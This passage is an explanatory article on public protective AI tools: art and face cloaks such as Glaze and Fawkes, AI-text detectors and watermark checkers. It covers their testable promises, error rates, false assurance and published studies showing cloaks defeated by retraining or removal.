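# Protective AI tools for the public: judging image cloaks, AI-text detectors and watermark detectors that can fail unnoticed

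## What the tools promise and what counts as false assurance

Protective AI tools are programs and web services that the public uses to guard against misuse of generative AI, which are models that produce text, images or sound on request. Three kinds are widely used. A cloak is a small change to an image, meant to be hard to see, that misleads AI models which process the image or train on it. An AI-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text. A watermark detector looks for a hidden signal that a generator placed in its own output. Some watermark detectors also read provenance records, which are signed data attached to a file that state how the file was made and edited.

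Researchers have defeated some of these tools, and others make mistakes at known rates. The person relying on one usually can't tell when it has failed. To judge a tool, people first need to know exactly what its maker promises, and slogans tend to be too vague for that. A promise can be tested once it states what the tool prevents or detects, against whom, and for how long.

### An artist cloaks a portfolio

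Illustrators who live on commissions have to post their work online because clients look there. They fear style mimicry, where someone trains a model on a few of an artist's works to produce new images in that style.

Developers train an image model on a huge number of pictures, each paired with descriptive text, and the model comes to associate words with visual features. Scientific American's *Inside the Race to Protect Artists from Artificial Intelligence* describes the result as a map with many dimensions, on which similar concepts lie close together. The model learns only from those pairings. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist, points out in University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* that if every dog picture in the training data carried the label "cat", the model would produce dogs when someone asked for a cat. Copying one artist takes far less training than building a model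 from scratch, because a person can take a finished model and train it a little further on that artist's works, a step known as fine-tuning.

A perturbation is the set of pixel changes that make up a cloak. It works because a change too small for a person to notice can move an image a long way on the model's map. This weakness was known before today's image generators existed. In *Artists Are Using Poisoned Pixel Cloaks to Protect Their Art From AI*, Mihai describes how an MIT student group showed in 2017 that altering a few pixels could make an AI system label a cat as guacamole. Glaze, which Zhao's lab released in March 2023, uses the same weakness to protect artists. The software computes small changes for each image separately, shifting it towards a very different style on the model's map. In the University of Chicago team's example, a model registers a realistic charcoal portrait as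 an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on such portraits and asks for the charcoal artist's style should get something else.

Glaze's promise, in testable form, is roughly that an image generator fine-tuned on an artist's cloaked works will not produce output that passes for that artist's style. The promise holds against the systems and countermeasures that the University of Chicago team has tested, and it lasts until someone devises a better countermeasure. The team tells artists that Glaze is "not a permanent solution" and that a future algorithm could expose art that is protected now. It also says that the tool does little or nothing for styles that the big models already contain, such as impressionism or popular kinds of anime.

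Glaze's promise, as worded, has two further limits. The tool does not stop anyone from collecting an image or training on it. The promise also covers only mimicry based on cloaked copies, so an illustrator with ten years of uncloaked work online is presumably less protected than one who is starting out.

Nightshade, from the same lab, is easy to confuse with Glaze but has a different purpose. It alters a picture so that a model misidentifies its contents, for example mistaking a motorcycle for a coffee mug. Enough such pictures in a training set damage the model. Mihai explains that the aim is to make training on unlicensed art so unreliable and expensive that companies change their methods or pay for clean data. If it works, that could help artists as a group, but it does not guarantee an individual illustrator that nobody will copy their style.

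Other makers make broader promises with less detail. Sanative AI, which makes a rival tool, uses the slogan "Protect all your images from AI generators" on its home page, *Sanative Anti-AI Watermarking*. The company calls its product a watermark, but it is a cloak, because it adds noise intended to confuse models. Nobody could test the slogan as written, because it doesn't specify which generators it covers, whether the protection works against a determined opponent, or how long it lasts. The company does tell users that they can re-apply protection as its algorithms improve. This suggests that older protection becomes less effective, but artists would have to infer that themselves.

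Artists have taken up cloaks in large numbers. TU Darmstadt's June 2025 announcement, *Light in the darkness*, reported more than 8.8 million combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade. For Glaze alone, Zhao counted five million in its first 21 months, and University of Chicago Magazine later reported almost seven million. Downloads are only a rough guide to the number of users, because one artist may download several versions, while those who use the lab's web service, WebGlaze, download nothing.

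### A teacher runs an essay through a detector

American teachers who doubt that a student wrote an essay now commonly paste it into an AI-text detector, which returns a score. *Hand in Hand*, a report by Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties nonprofit, found that 43% of teachers used such tools regularly in the 2024–25 school year and another 27% had tried them. According to GovTech, the sample was 806 middle and high school teachers who answered between June and August 2025. The tools' appeal is easy to understand, since 71% of the teachers said that student use of AI had given them the extra burden of working out whether a student's work was the student's own.

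Universities use detectors on an even larger scale. Turnitin sells plagiarism and AI-writing checks to schools and universities. Its *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026) analysed submissions to the company's detector from October 2025 to April 2026. Higher education accounted for 33 million submissions in the United States, 3.1 million in Australia and 2.1 million in the United Kingdom. Schools in the three countries added about five million.

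A testable promise for an AI-text detector needs two numbers, because a detector can go wrong in two ways, and DeJager (2026) warns in *84% of students use AI for homework* that real detectors do both. It can flag an essay that a student wrote unaided (a false positive), or it can pass a machine-written essay as the student's own (a false negative). The promise should therefore say that the detector flags at most so many in a hundred of the essays that students wrote themselves, and at least so many in a hundred of those that a language model wrote. It should also say whom the detector was tested against, since a student who pastes in a chatbot's answer untouched is much easier to catch than one who rewrites it. Even then, the promise may not hold for long, because the maker can only have tested the detector on models that existed at the time, and students will use newer ones.

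Even a teacher who knows how often a detector catches AI text and how often it wrongly flags human text can't tell how likely a flag is to be correct. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all checked items that are of the kind the tool looks for. Suppose, with invented figures, that a language model wrote 10 of 100 essays and students wrote the other 90. The detector flags 8 of the model's essays and 9 of the students'. More than half of the 17 flagged essays are therefore student-written, even though the detector correctly cleared 90% of the students' essays. If a model had written half of the 100 essays, the same detector would have flagged 45, 40 of them correctly.

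Nobody knows the base rate for a given class. DeJager cites a College Board survey in which 84% of high school students said they had used generative AI for schoolwork in 2025, but that covers everything from a little brainstorming to a whole essay. In Turnitin's figures, 19.4% of US university submissions had an AI-writing score above 80%, compared with 9.8% in the UK and 10.2% in Australia. These figures include the detector's false positives and miss its false negatives, so using them as the base rate for judging the detector would be circular.

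### A reader checks a picture for a watermark

Several companies now offer checks for people who want to know whether a photograph is real before they share it. Google puts an invisible watermark named SynthID into the output of its generators, and users can upload a file to its Gemini app and ask about it. According to Google figures from May 2026, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, the company had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos, and people had used the check in the Gemini app 50 million times. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images the same month and opened its own checker, which also looks for Content Credentials, a widely used industry format for provenance records (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026).

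The testable promise of a watermark detector is that it will find the mark in a file that came from a particular company's generators and still carries it, which is narrower than the reader's question. The promise doesn't cover generators that add no mark or add one the detector cannot read. Coverage differs even within one company. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* limits Gemini's watermark check to content from Google's own tools. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a separate detector, now opening to everyone, that also covers OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow.

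The promise against tampering is also limited. Both companies expect the watermark to survive ordinary handling, such as compression or a screenshot, but neither guarantees that it will survive everything. OpenAI images from before May 2026 have no SynthID watermark, even if nobody has altered the file. They may carry Content Credentials, which OpenAI began attaching in 2024, but uploading or resizing a file can remove those.

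Google suggests that users ask Gemini questions such as "Is this a real video?" A watermark check cannot settle that question. A detected watermark shows that a company's AI made or edited at least part of the file. If the check finds no watermark, the video could be a real recording, a fake from another generator, or a fake that has lost its watermark.

### Imperfect tools, broken tools and false assurance

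People often run together three complaints about these tools, and the remedies differ.

An imperfect tool makes mistakes at some rate. All of these tools are imperfect, and so are most useful instruments.

A tool is broken when it no longer does what its maker promised against the people it was intended to stop. A method announced by TU Darmstadt has already broken cloaks in the laboratory by stripping the protection from images. Whether a tool is broken depends on whom its maker promised it would work against. A cloak that fails against an adaptive attack, in which someone knows the cloak is there and chooses a method accordingly, may still work against a casual copier who never checks for one.

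False assurance is a user's belief that a tool protects them more than it does. A tool can work exactly as documented and still give users false assurance. For example, an artist who paints in a familiar impressionist style might cloak everything with Glaze and feel safe, although the University of Chicago team behind it has told artists plainly that it is weak for such styles. The artist's confidence is misplaced even if nobody has broken the tool, because the team never promised that protection.

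An imperfect tool gives no false assurance to a user who knows its limits. Suppose the photograph in the group chat is a fake that has lost its watermark and provenance record, and two readers upload it to OpenAI's checker. The checker finds nothing, and OpenAI has designed it to draw no definite conclusion in that case. The first reader loses only a minute, because he treats the question as open and looks for the original source. The second reader takes "nothing found" to mean "genuine" and forwards the picture to everyone, so only he is worse off for having used the checker.

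A maker's wording can influence what people conclude when a detector finds no watermark. OpenAI declines to conclude anything from a missing mark, but Google tells users that if Gemini detects no SynthID watermark, "it means the image or video wasn't created or edited by Google AI". Google contradicts this further down the same help page, where it concedes that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. Readers who stop at the first statement get false assurance from Google's own wording.

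False assurance persists because the person relying on the tool usually gets no sign that it has failed. A cloaked painting looks the same to its owner whether or not the cloak still works, and the mimicry takes place on a stranger's computer. A wrong detector score looks just like a right one. Without a bad experience to correct them, users stay as confident as the maker's description first made them.

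Misplaced confidence does damage partly by leading people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. An artist without a cloak might keep their best pieces offline or post them only in low resolution. Those precautions limit the art's exposure, but they do not depend on software continuing to work. An artist who drops them because of a cloak gains exposure but takes on a risk that is hard to see. That may be a sensible trade, and comfort has some value of its own. Scientific American reports that cloaks have given artists "much-needed peace of mind", but also that experts warn they are no long-term solution. The trade is sensible only if the artist knows about that warning.

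The other kind of damage comes from treating a detector's error as proof. Turnitin claimed in a headline that American students were "outsourcing writing to AI at twice the rate" of their peers, but it measured how often its detector gave a high score, and the release mentions no error rate. The comparison between countries may still be roughly sound, since the same detector scored all three and a twofold gap probably isn't all error. Treating a high score as proof is much worse for a single essay, because errors can't average out. Teachers surveyed by Laird and colleagues reported accusations at their schools that nobody could prove or that turned out to be false.

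Even if an artist and a teacher overrate their tools equally, the risks therefore fall on different people. The artist is the person the cloak is meant to protect, and can decide that a weak one is better than nothing. The teacher uses a detector to judge someone else, so if it is wrong about an honest essay, the person harmed is a student who neither chose the tool nor agreed to its error rate. Watermark checks can involve either kind of risk. A reader may only want to avoid being fooled, but an editor who rejects a photographer's picture because of a check is judging the photographer. A cloak maker can inform the person at risk by explaining the tool's limits to the artist who uses it, but a detector company that explains them to the teacher has not yet informed the student.

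## Checking a face cloak against recognition systems built later

People use face cloaks to stop strangers from identifying them. A user alters her photos before posting them, so that someone who later photographs her in the street and searches for her face gets a wrong name or none. The best-known face cloak is Fawkes, which Ben Zhao's lab at the University of Chicago released in July 2020, more than two years before Glaze. Fawkes has been public for over six years, long enough to show what happens to cloaked photos as recognition systems improve.

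### How a face becomes a match

*SoK*, a survey by Wenger, Shan and colleagues of tools against face recognition, describes how a typical system works. The system relies on a feature extractor, a neural network that turns a photo of a face into a list of numbers. Its builders train it on millions of labelled faces until photos of the same person produce similar lists and photos of different people produce very different ones. The operator then runs the extractor over photos of named people, many of them copied from social media, and stores each list with the person's name. When given a new photo, the system computes its list, finds the closest stored list and, if the two are close enough, returns the name attached to it.

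Suppose the list had only two numbers, with figures invented for this example. Ana's holiday photo, stored under her name, gives (2, 4), and a photo of a man called Ben gives (7, 3). A street camera photographs Ana, and that picture gives (2, 3). It is 1 unit from her holiday photo and 5 from Ben's, so the system names Ana. If she had posted only a cloaked copy that gives (9, 9), the nearest stored photo would be Ben's. The system would name Ben, or nobody if the operator counts 5 units as too far.

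*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) explains how the software makes such a copy. The software picks another person from a public collection whose photos produce lists far from the user's. For each of the user's photos x, it then looks for the pixel changes δ that bring the extractor's list for the altered photo, g(x + δ), as close as possible to g(t), the list for the other person's photo t, while keeping a measure of visible distortion under a fixed limit.

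*LowKey* followed in January 2021 (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021). The tool alters a photo to move its list of numbers as far as possible from the original, in whatever direction works, with a penalty for visible change, and does this on four extractors at once. A user can't know which extractor an operator has, so both tools depend on transfer, the tendency of a change that fools one extractor to fool others too.

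### Tests against the recognisers of the day

In the first tests of Fawkes, Shan and colleagues uploaded 50 cloaked photos of one of its developers to the recognition services of Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese system Face++, then searched with 32 uncloaked photos of the same person. With the stronger version of the cloak, none of the services recognised the person in any of the 32 photos.

Six months after Fawkes's release, Cherepanova and colleagues published a harder test. They used photos of 530 named people, cloaked the photos of 100 of them, and added photos of many strangers when testing Amazon's system. The table gives the share of searches for those 100 people that found the right person. In the middle row, a search succeeds if the right person is among the 50 closest photos, because police often work from a list of candidates.

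| Service and measure | Uncloaked photos | Cloaked with Fawkes | Cloaked with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, closest 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Part of the gap between the two sets of Fawkes results probably exists because Fawkes's developers expected an operator to train a small classifier on each person's photos. Such a classifier is easier to mislead than a plain search for the nearest list. A gallery of 50 photos is also an easy test.

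LowKey's results are close to perfect, but they apply to face recognition services as they were around the start of 2021. A photo posted then may still be in someone's database today.

### Two games

In the month Fawkes came out, FLHerne (2020), a reader of the Linux news site LWN.net, objected in *Image "Cloaking" for Personal Privacy* that the tool would have to fool future recognisers as well as existing ones, since the altered photos "will be out there indefinitely". A year later, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) turned much the same objection into a formal argument in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, which describes two games between a user and an operator.

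The static game has one round. The user cloaks her photos, the operator builds a recogniser from them, and someone then shows it an ordinary photo of her. She wins if the recogniser gets her name wrong and her cloaked photos still look normal. The makers of Fawkes and LowKey tested their tools in essentially this way.

The dynamic game has many rounds. In each one, the user posts new photos, perhaps with a better cloak, and the operator adds them to everything collected before. Either side may change its method between rounds, but the user cannot change a photo that the operator has already copied.

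Suppose Ana posts her cloaked photos in round one and an operator copies them. She can delete the originals or download a stronger cloak, but the operator's copies stay as they were. In round five, say, the operator gets a recogniser that can identify her despite the round-one cloak. The operator can then build Ana's entry from the round-one photos alone, however good her newer cloaks are, because her face has hardly changed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a system trained on photos of someone at 20 can reliably recognise the same person at 30.

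This is why they conclude that no arms race is possible. In an arms race, each side can respond to the other's last move, but Ana can't change the copies of her photos in a database she doesn't control. Her cloak must work against every recogniser that anyone ever runs on those copies for as long as she still resembles them, while the operator needs only one recogniser that defeats it. An artist who posts a cloaked painting likewise can't change the cloak on copies that others have already saved.

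An operator can defeat a cloak in two ways. An adaptive operator downloads the cloaking tool, which must be public for ordinary people to use it, and trains a recogniser on photos cloaked with it. The other way is to wait for a better extractor. Even an operator who has never heard of Fawkes may defeat the cloaks by replacing an old extractor and running the new one over stored photos, without noticing that the photos were cloaked.

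### What happened when researchers played the operator

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tried both strategies in 2021 on FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity played the user. The team cloaked 70% of that person's photos, representing those the user would have posted, at the tool's strongest setting, and searched with the uncloaked rest. The database also held uncloaked photos of the other 529 people. The team repeated this with 20 different users and averaged how often the recogniser got the user's name wrong.

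The first test used WebFace, an extractor that Fawkes's first version had used to compute its cloaks. WebFace misidentified cloaked users 55–77% of the time, depending on the cloaking tool, and uncloaked people 8% of the time. So the cloaks worked, although someone with several street photos of the same person might still have got a correct match from one of them.

The team then trained WebFace on cloaked and uncloaked photos of other celebrities, so that both kinds gave similar lists. After that, the cloaks gave no advantage. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a plain-language account of the work, reports an error of 5–8% for everybody, cloaked or not. The team also trained a separate program to spot cloaked photos, and it found 99.8% of them with almost no false alarms. Being detected is itself a risk, since police might take an interest in people who try to hide.

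Waiting for a newer recogniser worked nearly as well. Fawkes's first version did little against any extractor except WebFace. Version 1.0, a major update from April 2021, targeted a newer extractor called Celeb1M, fooled it every time, and also worked against several older ones. But it failed against MagFace, which other researchers had published in March 2021, before the update came out. LowKey held up against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, that the team had adapted to faces. That recogniser got LowKey users wrong 16% of the time, compared with about 8% for uncloaked photos, so LowKey still gave some protection, though not much to rely on.

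In the test most relevant to the arms race, the team simulated a user who updates Fawkes by cloaking half of the user's photos with the old version and half with the new one. Celeb1M made errors only 6% of the time, although the new version alone had fooled it every time. A search for the nearest stored photo needs only one usable photo to succeed, and many of those cloaked with the old version were usable.

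For the same reason, one uncloaked photo among cloaked ones was enough to break the protection. In Ana's example, ten cloaked copies at (9, 9) don't help if her employer's website also has a plain portrait at (2, 4). Shan and colleagues had seen a milder form of this in their own tests, where protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of a user's photos were uncloaked. Anyone whose face was online before July 2020 had therefore lost much of the benefit before the first cloak was released. An operator could use only photos from before that date.

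Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also tested whether alterations to pictures other than faces stop working on newer systems. They altered ordinary pictures to mislead four image classifiers that were among the best in 2015. The share of pictures for which the correct label was among the top five guesses fell from 93% to zero. For a 2020 classifier, the share was 86% on the same altered pictures.

### One user's photos, 2020 to 2026

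Ana is invented, but the public events in this timeline are real.

| Date | What happens | What Ana could know |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | She posts 20 photos cloaked with the first version of Fawkes. An operator copies them. | Shan and colleagues say that the tool is not future-proof. |
| January 2021 | Cherepanova and colleagues publish their test. | Fawkes does little against Amazon's and Microsoft's services. |
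| April 2021 | Fawkes 1.0 comes out. She uses it for her new photos. | The developers have improved the tool. |
| June 2021 | Radiya-Dixit and colleagues publish their experiment. | Her 2020 photos can cancel the benefit of the update. |
| 2026 | The operator matches a street photo to the 2020 copies. | Nothing, unless someone tells her. |

It is hard to say when Ana's protection failed, because that depends on the extractor. She was never protected against several of the extractors in the 2021 experiment, because they were older than Fawkes and its first version did not work against them. Her protection against others lasted until the operator upgraded. She could have known about the general risk on the day she posted, and about specific failures five months later if she read research papers. She gets no sign of the match itself.

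Even perfect information after August 2020 would have come too late to protect the photos the operator had already copied. She could still usefully have stopped posting, or taken the old photos down to prevent further copying.

BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) recounts that in early 2021 Fawkes's developers found evidence that Microsoft's service had adapted to their tool, which they promptly patched. A notice from the University of Chicago that year mentioned a "cat-and-mouse arms race" with Microsoft. Emily Wenger, one of the developers, had already used the cat-and-mouse comparison in ABS-CBN News' *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition*. The comparison fits the software, since a patch can make it effective again, but not the position of its users, because the patch doesn't change photos they have already cloaked.

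### How far the argument reaches

The 2021 experiment made the operator's job too easy in some ways. Every photo in FaceScrub carries the right name, and only one person at a time used a cloak. Other choices favoured the user. The team counted only the closest match, whereas the police might accept 50 candidates, and the photos were already cropped and aligned, so the cloaks did not have to survive an operator's own processing. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues hold that their main conclusion doesn't depend on such details. That seems right insofar as the conclusion rests on the operator acting after the user, but the exact percentages probably would not carry over to a database of millions of scraped photos.

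An operator might also make no effort to defeat cloaks, because few people use them and, as Wenger and colleagues note, the makers of these tools assume a large system that isn't aimed at anyone in particular. This makes the adaptive strategy less likely, since it takes deliberate work. It makes little difference to waiting, because operators have ordinary reasons to want a more accurate extractor, and they must recompute their stored lists when they switch. Resisting cloaks also doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues combined MagFace with a more resistant model and matched or beat MagFace's accuracy on uncloaked photos.

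An operator who waits for a newer recogniser still might not get one that beats a particular cloak. MagFace was newer than LowKey, but LowKey fooled it anyway, so an operator who had upgraded to MagFace would have gained nothing against LowKey users. The order of moves means Ana can't respond once a recogniser beats her cloak, but the idea that one eventually will is a prediction based on a handful of extractors and the trend in image classifiers. It looks like a good prediction, given how much computer vision has improved since, but we can't tell from it how long a particular cloak will last. Someone who only needs to stay unrecognised for a few months might reasonably care more about that than about what happens in ten years.

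According to ICLR Blogposts, the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept how final its conclusion was. Wenger and colleagues, all four of whom helped develop Fawkes, largely came to accept that conclusion. They found that no existing tool gives strong protection against recognisers that keep improving. They write that an operator who has a protected photo can keep trying, and wins if an attempt succeeds "either in 1 month or 1 year".

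A person can instead alter what the camera sees at the moment of recognition, and researchers have built patterned glasses and hat stickers for this purpose. The operator has already chosen a recogniser and filled the database by then, so the wearer, unlike someone who cloaks photos, acts second and can pick a pattern that defeats that recogniser. Old uncloaked photos do no harm, since the wearer is not trying to corrupt the database. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that this situation favours the person hiding.

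Shan and colleagues objected that accessories such as patterned glasses are conspicuous, and that designing them takes full access to the recogniser, which a passer-by won't have. The protection also covers only one search. Operators often keep the pictures they search with. According to Wenger and colleagues, the US border agency adds photos of foreign travellers to a larger government database. If someone stores the picture of the person in the patterned glasses and runs it through a newer recogniser in 2030, the wearer is in the same position as Ana.

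### Face cloaks in 2026

Fawkes was still available in early 2026, when BGR recommended it to readers, but its developers had last updated it in May 2022. By that update, people had downloaded it more than 840,000 times. BGR warned that newer AI systems may have overcome it, and suggested giving a chatbot the original and cloaked photos and asking whether they show the same person. If the chatbot answers no, BGR says, Fawkes still protects the user from that tool. Passing this test doesn't show that Fawkes works against a dedicated face recogniser or the chatbot's next version. The University of Maryland tells users that applying LowKey's filter to images "impedes their use in face recognition systems", without naming a recogniser or a date.

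Another weakness of face cloaks is that few people use them regularly, partly because the supposedly invisible changes are visible enough to spoil a portrait. In *AuraMask*, Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) trained cloaks to look like Instagram filters instead of trying to hide the change. They made 40 looks, each with a single-target version trained against one extractor, ArcFace, and an ensemble version trained against both ArcFace and VGGFace. They tested both versions on a third extractor, Facenet, which had not been used to train either.

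The version matters a lot for Moon, the black-and-white filter. The researchers checked whether each extractor would still match a filtered photo to its unfiltered original. With the ensemble version, ArcFace made the match 1% of the time, VGGFace 8% and Facenet 10%. With the single-target version, ArcFace still made the match 1% of the time, but VGGFace did so nearly 100% of the time and Facenet 87%.

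They then asked 630 people, in two rounds of 315, how acceptable they found the results. Each participant compared an original photo with an altered copy and answered eight questions, such as whether they would share such a picture. Moon scored clearly higher than both Fawkes and LowKey in both rounds. Three other AuraMask filters also scored higher on average, but not always by a statistically reliable margin. When participants picked up to three favourites from fourteen options, they chose most of the AuraMask filters more often than the older tools.

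The study used only the single-target version. Lagogiannis and colleagues left out the ensemble filters because they assumed people would dislike the results, which sometimes included an altered nose or ghostly shapes around the face. So the filters that people liked barely work on recognisers they weren't trained against, and nobody has yet asked people about the filters that work better. Participants also judged photos of strangers, and may be fussier about their own faces.

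The protection also mostly disappears when both photos in a pair have the same filter. ArcFace matched 94% of pairs in which both photos had the ensemble version of the Nashville filter. The researchers suggest that users could vary their filters, but in their results for the ensemble version, this gave strong protection only when one of the two filters was Sutro, which darkens the edges of a photo. With other combinations, ArcFace and VGGFace matched the photos about as often as they match unfiltered ones, and Facenet matched them about half the time.

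Lagogiannis and colleagues accept as valid the criticism that face cloaks create a false sense of security, but say it holds a weak party to a standard meant for equals. In their view, an individual facing a government or a large company cannot expect a guarantee, but a cloak can still provide cover, delay recognition, make evasion deniable or register a protest, as long as users are told about its limits. Deniability and protest don't depend much on whether the recognition system was built after the cloak, and a cloak that looks like an ordinary Instagram filter does seem to offer more deniability than Fawkes. Delay does depend on it, and a user can plan around a delay only if she has some idea how long it will last.

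AuraMask's tests don't show whether its cloaks work against newer recognition systems, because all three extractors date from 2015 to 2019. A cloak's maker could check this by keeping a batch of cloaked photos unchanged and running each year's new recognisers on them. Publishing the results by date would show users roughly how long earlier versions had worked, which is about the best available guide to how long the current one will.

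## Checking an art cloak against people who try to remove it

A face recogniser only has to return the right name, but someone copying an artist needs a picture they can sell. A client has no use for one that is roughly in the right style but full of stray brushstrokes. Ben Zhao's lab, which had made Fawkes, relied on this difference when it designed Glaze. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) argued that the retraining that defeats face cloaks would not work on art, because even a weakened cloak would leave enough of the wrong style in the output to spoil it. Other researchers have since tested this by trying to remove the cloaks.

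### How Glaze computes a style cloak

The lab tried two face cloaks, Fawkes and LowKey, on art, and both did badly even when the changes were strong enough for anyone to see. A face recogniser's feature extractor records little besides identity. An image generator's extractor records almost everything in the picture, including objects, positions and colours, because the generator has to rebuild the picture from those features. A cloak that tries to change all of them at once wastes most of its permitted change on details such as the position of a tree.

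Glaze concentrates on style. The software first picks a target style, T. It measures how far the artist's work lies from many known styles and chooses at random among those that are fairly distant, but not the most distant. It then uses an image generator to repaint each artwork x in that style, with the same subject and composition. The artist never posts the repainted version, Ω(x, T), which only serves as a guide. Finally, Glaze looks for the pixel changes δ that solve this problem:

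minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p

Here Φ is the feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and Dist is the distance between two such lists. Glaze makes the cloaked artwork's list as close as it can to the repainted version's, while keeping the visible change below a limit, p. It measures that change with LPIPS, a score meant to track how different two pictures look to a person.

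Suppose the list had only two numbers, one for subject and one for style. A charcoal portrait might be (3, 1), and the same portrait repainted in the style of Van Gogh (3, 9). Only the style number differs, so the cloak alters the portrait only to raise that number. If the limit on visible change stops the cloak at (3, 6), a model trained on such portraits learns a style between charcoal and Van Gogh. Real lists are far longer, and style affects more than one number.

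Shan and colleagues expected a partial shift like this to be enough, because whatever remains of the shift appears in the picture a generator makes. A weakened face cloak, by contrast, may achieve nothing, because a recogniser either gets the name right or it doesn't.

### How Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and Nightshade differ

Most copiers use Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone can download and fine-tune. Its encoder compresses a picture into a list of numbers, and its denoiser learns to recover such lists from random noise, guided by a text description. Glaze alters a picture so that the encoder produces a misleading list.

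Mist, which other researchers released in 2023, can also target the encoder, but it pushes the artwork towards an unrelated image instead of a repainted version of itself. Another mode targets the denoiser. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe Mist's changes as easier to see than Glaze's. Mist's developers reported in *Mist* (2023) that the cloak still worked after the picture was cropped and resized, when competing cloaks did not.

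Anti-DreamBooth was designed to protect photos of people, but it also works on art. It defends against DreamBooth, a way of fine-tuning a generator on a few pictures of one subject so that it can put that person in any scene. Anti-DreamBooth makes the denoiser's errors on the cloaked photos as large as possible. Fine-tuning could teach a model to correct those errors, so the software repeatedly fine-tunes a model while it computes the cloak. *Anti-DreamBooth* (2023) reports tests in which a simulated copier had four photos. The protection still worked when two of them were cloaked but weakened when more than two were clean.

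Nightshade needs a different kind of test, because it is meant to corrupt what a model learns about a concept. *Nightshade* (2023) reports success rates of 70–80% with 50 poisoned pictures of a concept, and more than 84% with 200. The damage can also spread to related concepts, so that poisoned pictures of dogs affect what the model draws for "wolf" or "puppy". These results don't measure whether a copier can reproduce an illustrator's style.

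### What artists thought of Glaze's protection

Shan and colleagues asked artists to judge Glaze, reasonably assuming that artists know best whether a picture captures a style. They recruited 1,156 people from the art community, 151 of whom took a second, longer survey. The researchers fine-tuned image generators on work by historical painters and by four current artists, who lent unpublished pieces. Participants saw four originals beside four imitations and rated how well the protection had worked.

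When the art had no cloak, only 4–5% of participants said protection had succeeded, so the imitations were usually convincing. With Glaze, 93–94% said it had succeeded. The figure was about 92% on scenario.gg, a commercial service that trained models on users' uploads, and still 87% when only a quarter of the copier's training pictures had cloaks. That is much better than the result for face cloaks, which a single uncloaked photo can defeat.

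For these tests, the researchers set the limit on visible change at a level where more than 92% of artists were willing to post the cloaked image. Almost a third would have accepted four times as much change, which is easy to see. Some explained that they already posted low-resolution copies or put visible watermarks on their pictures.

The researchers also tried to defeat their own tool. They degraded the cloaked pictures to disrupt the perturbation, tried to repair the damage, and retrained the feature extractor on cloaked art, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had done with faces. At least 85% of participants still rated the protection a success.

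These ratings counted a blurred or noisy imitation as a success for Glaze, even if the cloak's false style was gone. That is reasonable because a client would reject such a picture, but it also means the result depended on how well the researchers could repair the damage from their own removal attempts. A copier who was better at repairs would get a better imitation from the same cloaked art.

### The 2024 retest

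Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested that possibility on Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). Two of the four researchers had also worked on the 2021 face-cloak experiment. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists, cloaked 18 pictures by each at high protection settings, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the results. They did this once with no attempt at removal, as a baseline, and once with each of four removal methods. Three of the methods only process the pictures before training, using tools that were freely available. The fourth also requires access to the model's inner workings, but it did no better.

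The team then used each fine-tuned model to generate pictures of the same ten things, such as a shoe or a castle in the jungle. Five raters compared each picture with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. They judged separately which picture looked better and which better fitted the artist's style.

This gives 50 votes per artist for each question. If 20 of them favour the picture made from cloaked art, the method's success rate is 40%. A rate of 50% means raters can't tell the two kinds of mimicry apart, so the cloak has had no effect. A rate near zero means the cloak nearly always makes the imitation worse.

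The best removal method had a median success rate above 40% against every tool. The table gives averages across the ten artists.

| Tool | No removal, style | No removal, quality | Best method, style | Best method, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | 31% | 22% | 42% | 39% |
| Mist | 19% | 9% | 44% | 43% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 22% | 12% | 44% | 45% |

All three cloaks gave some protection against a copier who ignored them, but very little against one who made a modest effort to remove them. Every tool used in the best removal method already existed when the cloaks came out, so an artist who cloaked her portfolio in Glaze's first month may never have had much protection against a copier who tried to remove the cloak. By contrast, some Fawkes cloaks failed only after a better recogniser came out.

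Hönig and colleagues also calculated success rates using only the method, out of four, that raters liked best for each picture. This raised the average success rate above 50% for every tool. A real copier can try several methods and keep the best result. But the comparison allowed four attempts from cloaked art and only one from unprotected art, and it used the same votes to pick the best method and to measure its success. Some of the excess over 50% would therefore appear even if the four methods differed only by luck. The figures for the single best method are more reliable.

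The raters were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Hönig and colleagues would have preferred artists, but most they approached were reluctant to join a study that exposed weaknesses in tools they valued. Careless raters would pull every result towards 50%, which would make the cloaks look weaker than they are. Carelessness can't explain much here, because the same pool gave uncleaned Mist pictures only 9% on quality. Artists might notice differences that the raters missed, but they also lose money if ordinary customers are satisfied with the copy.

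### Why Glaze did worse before anyone attacked it

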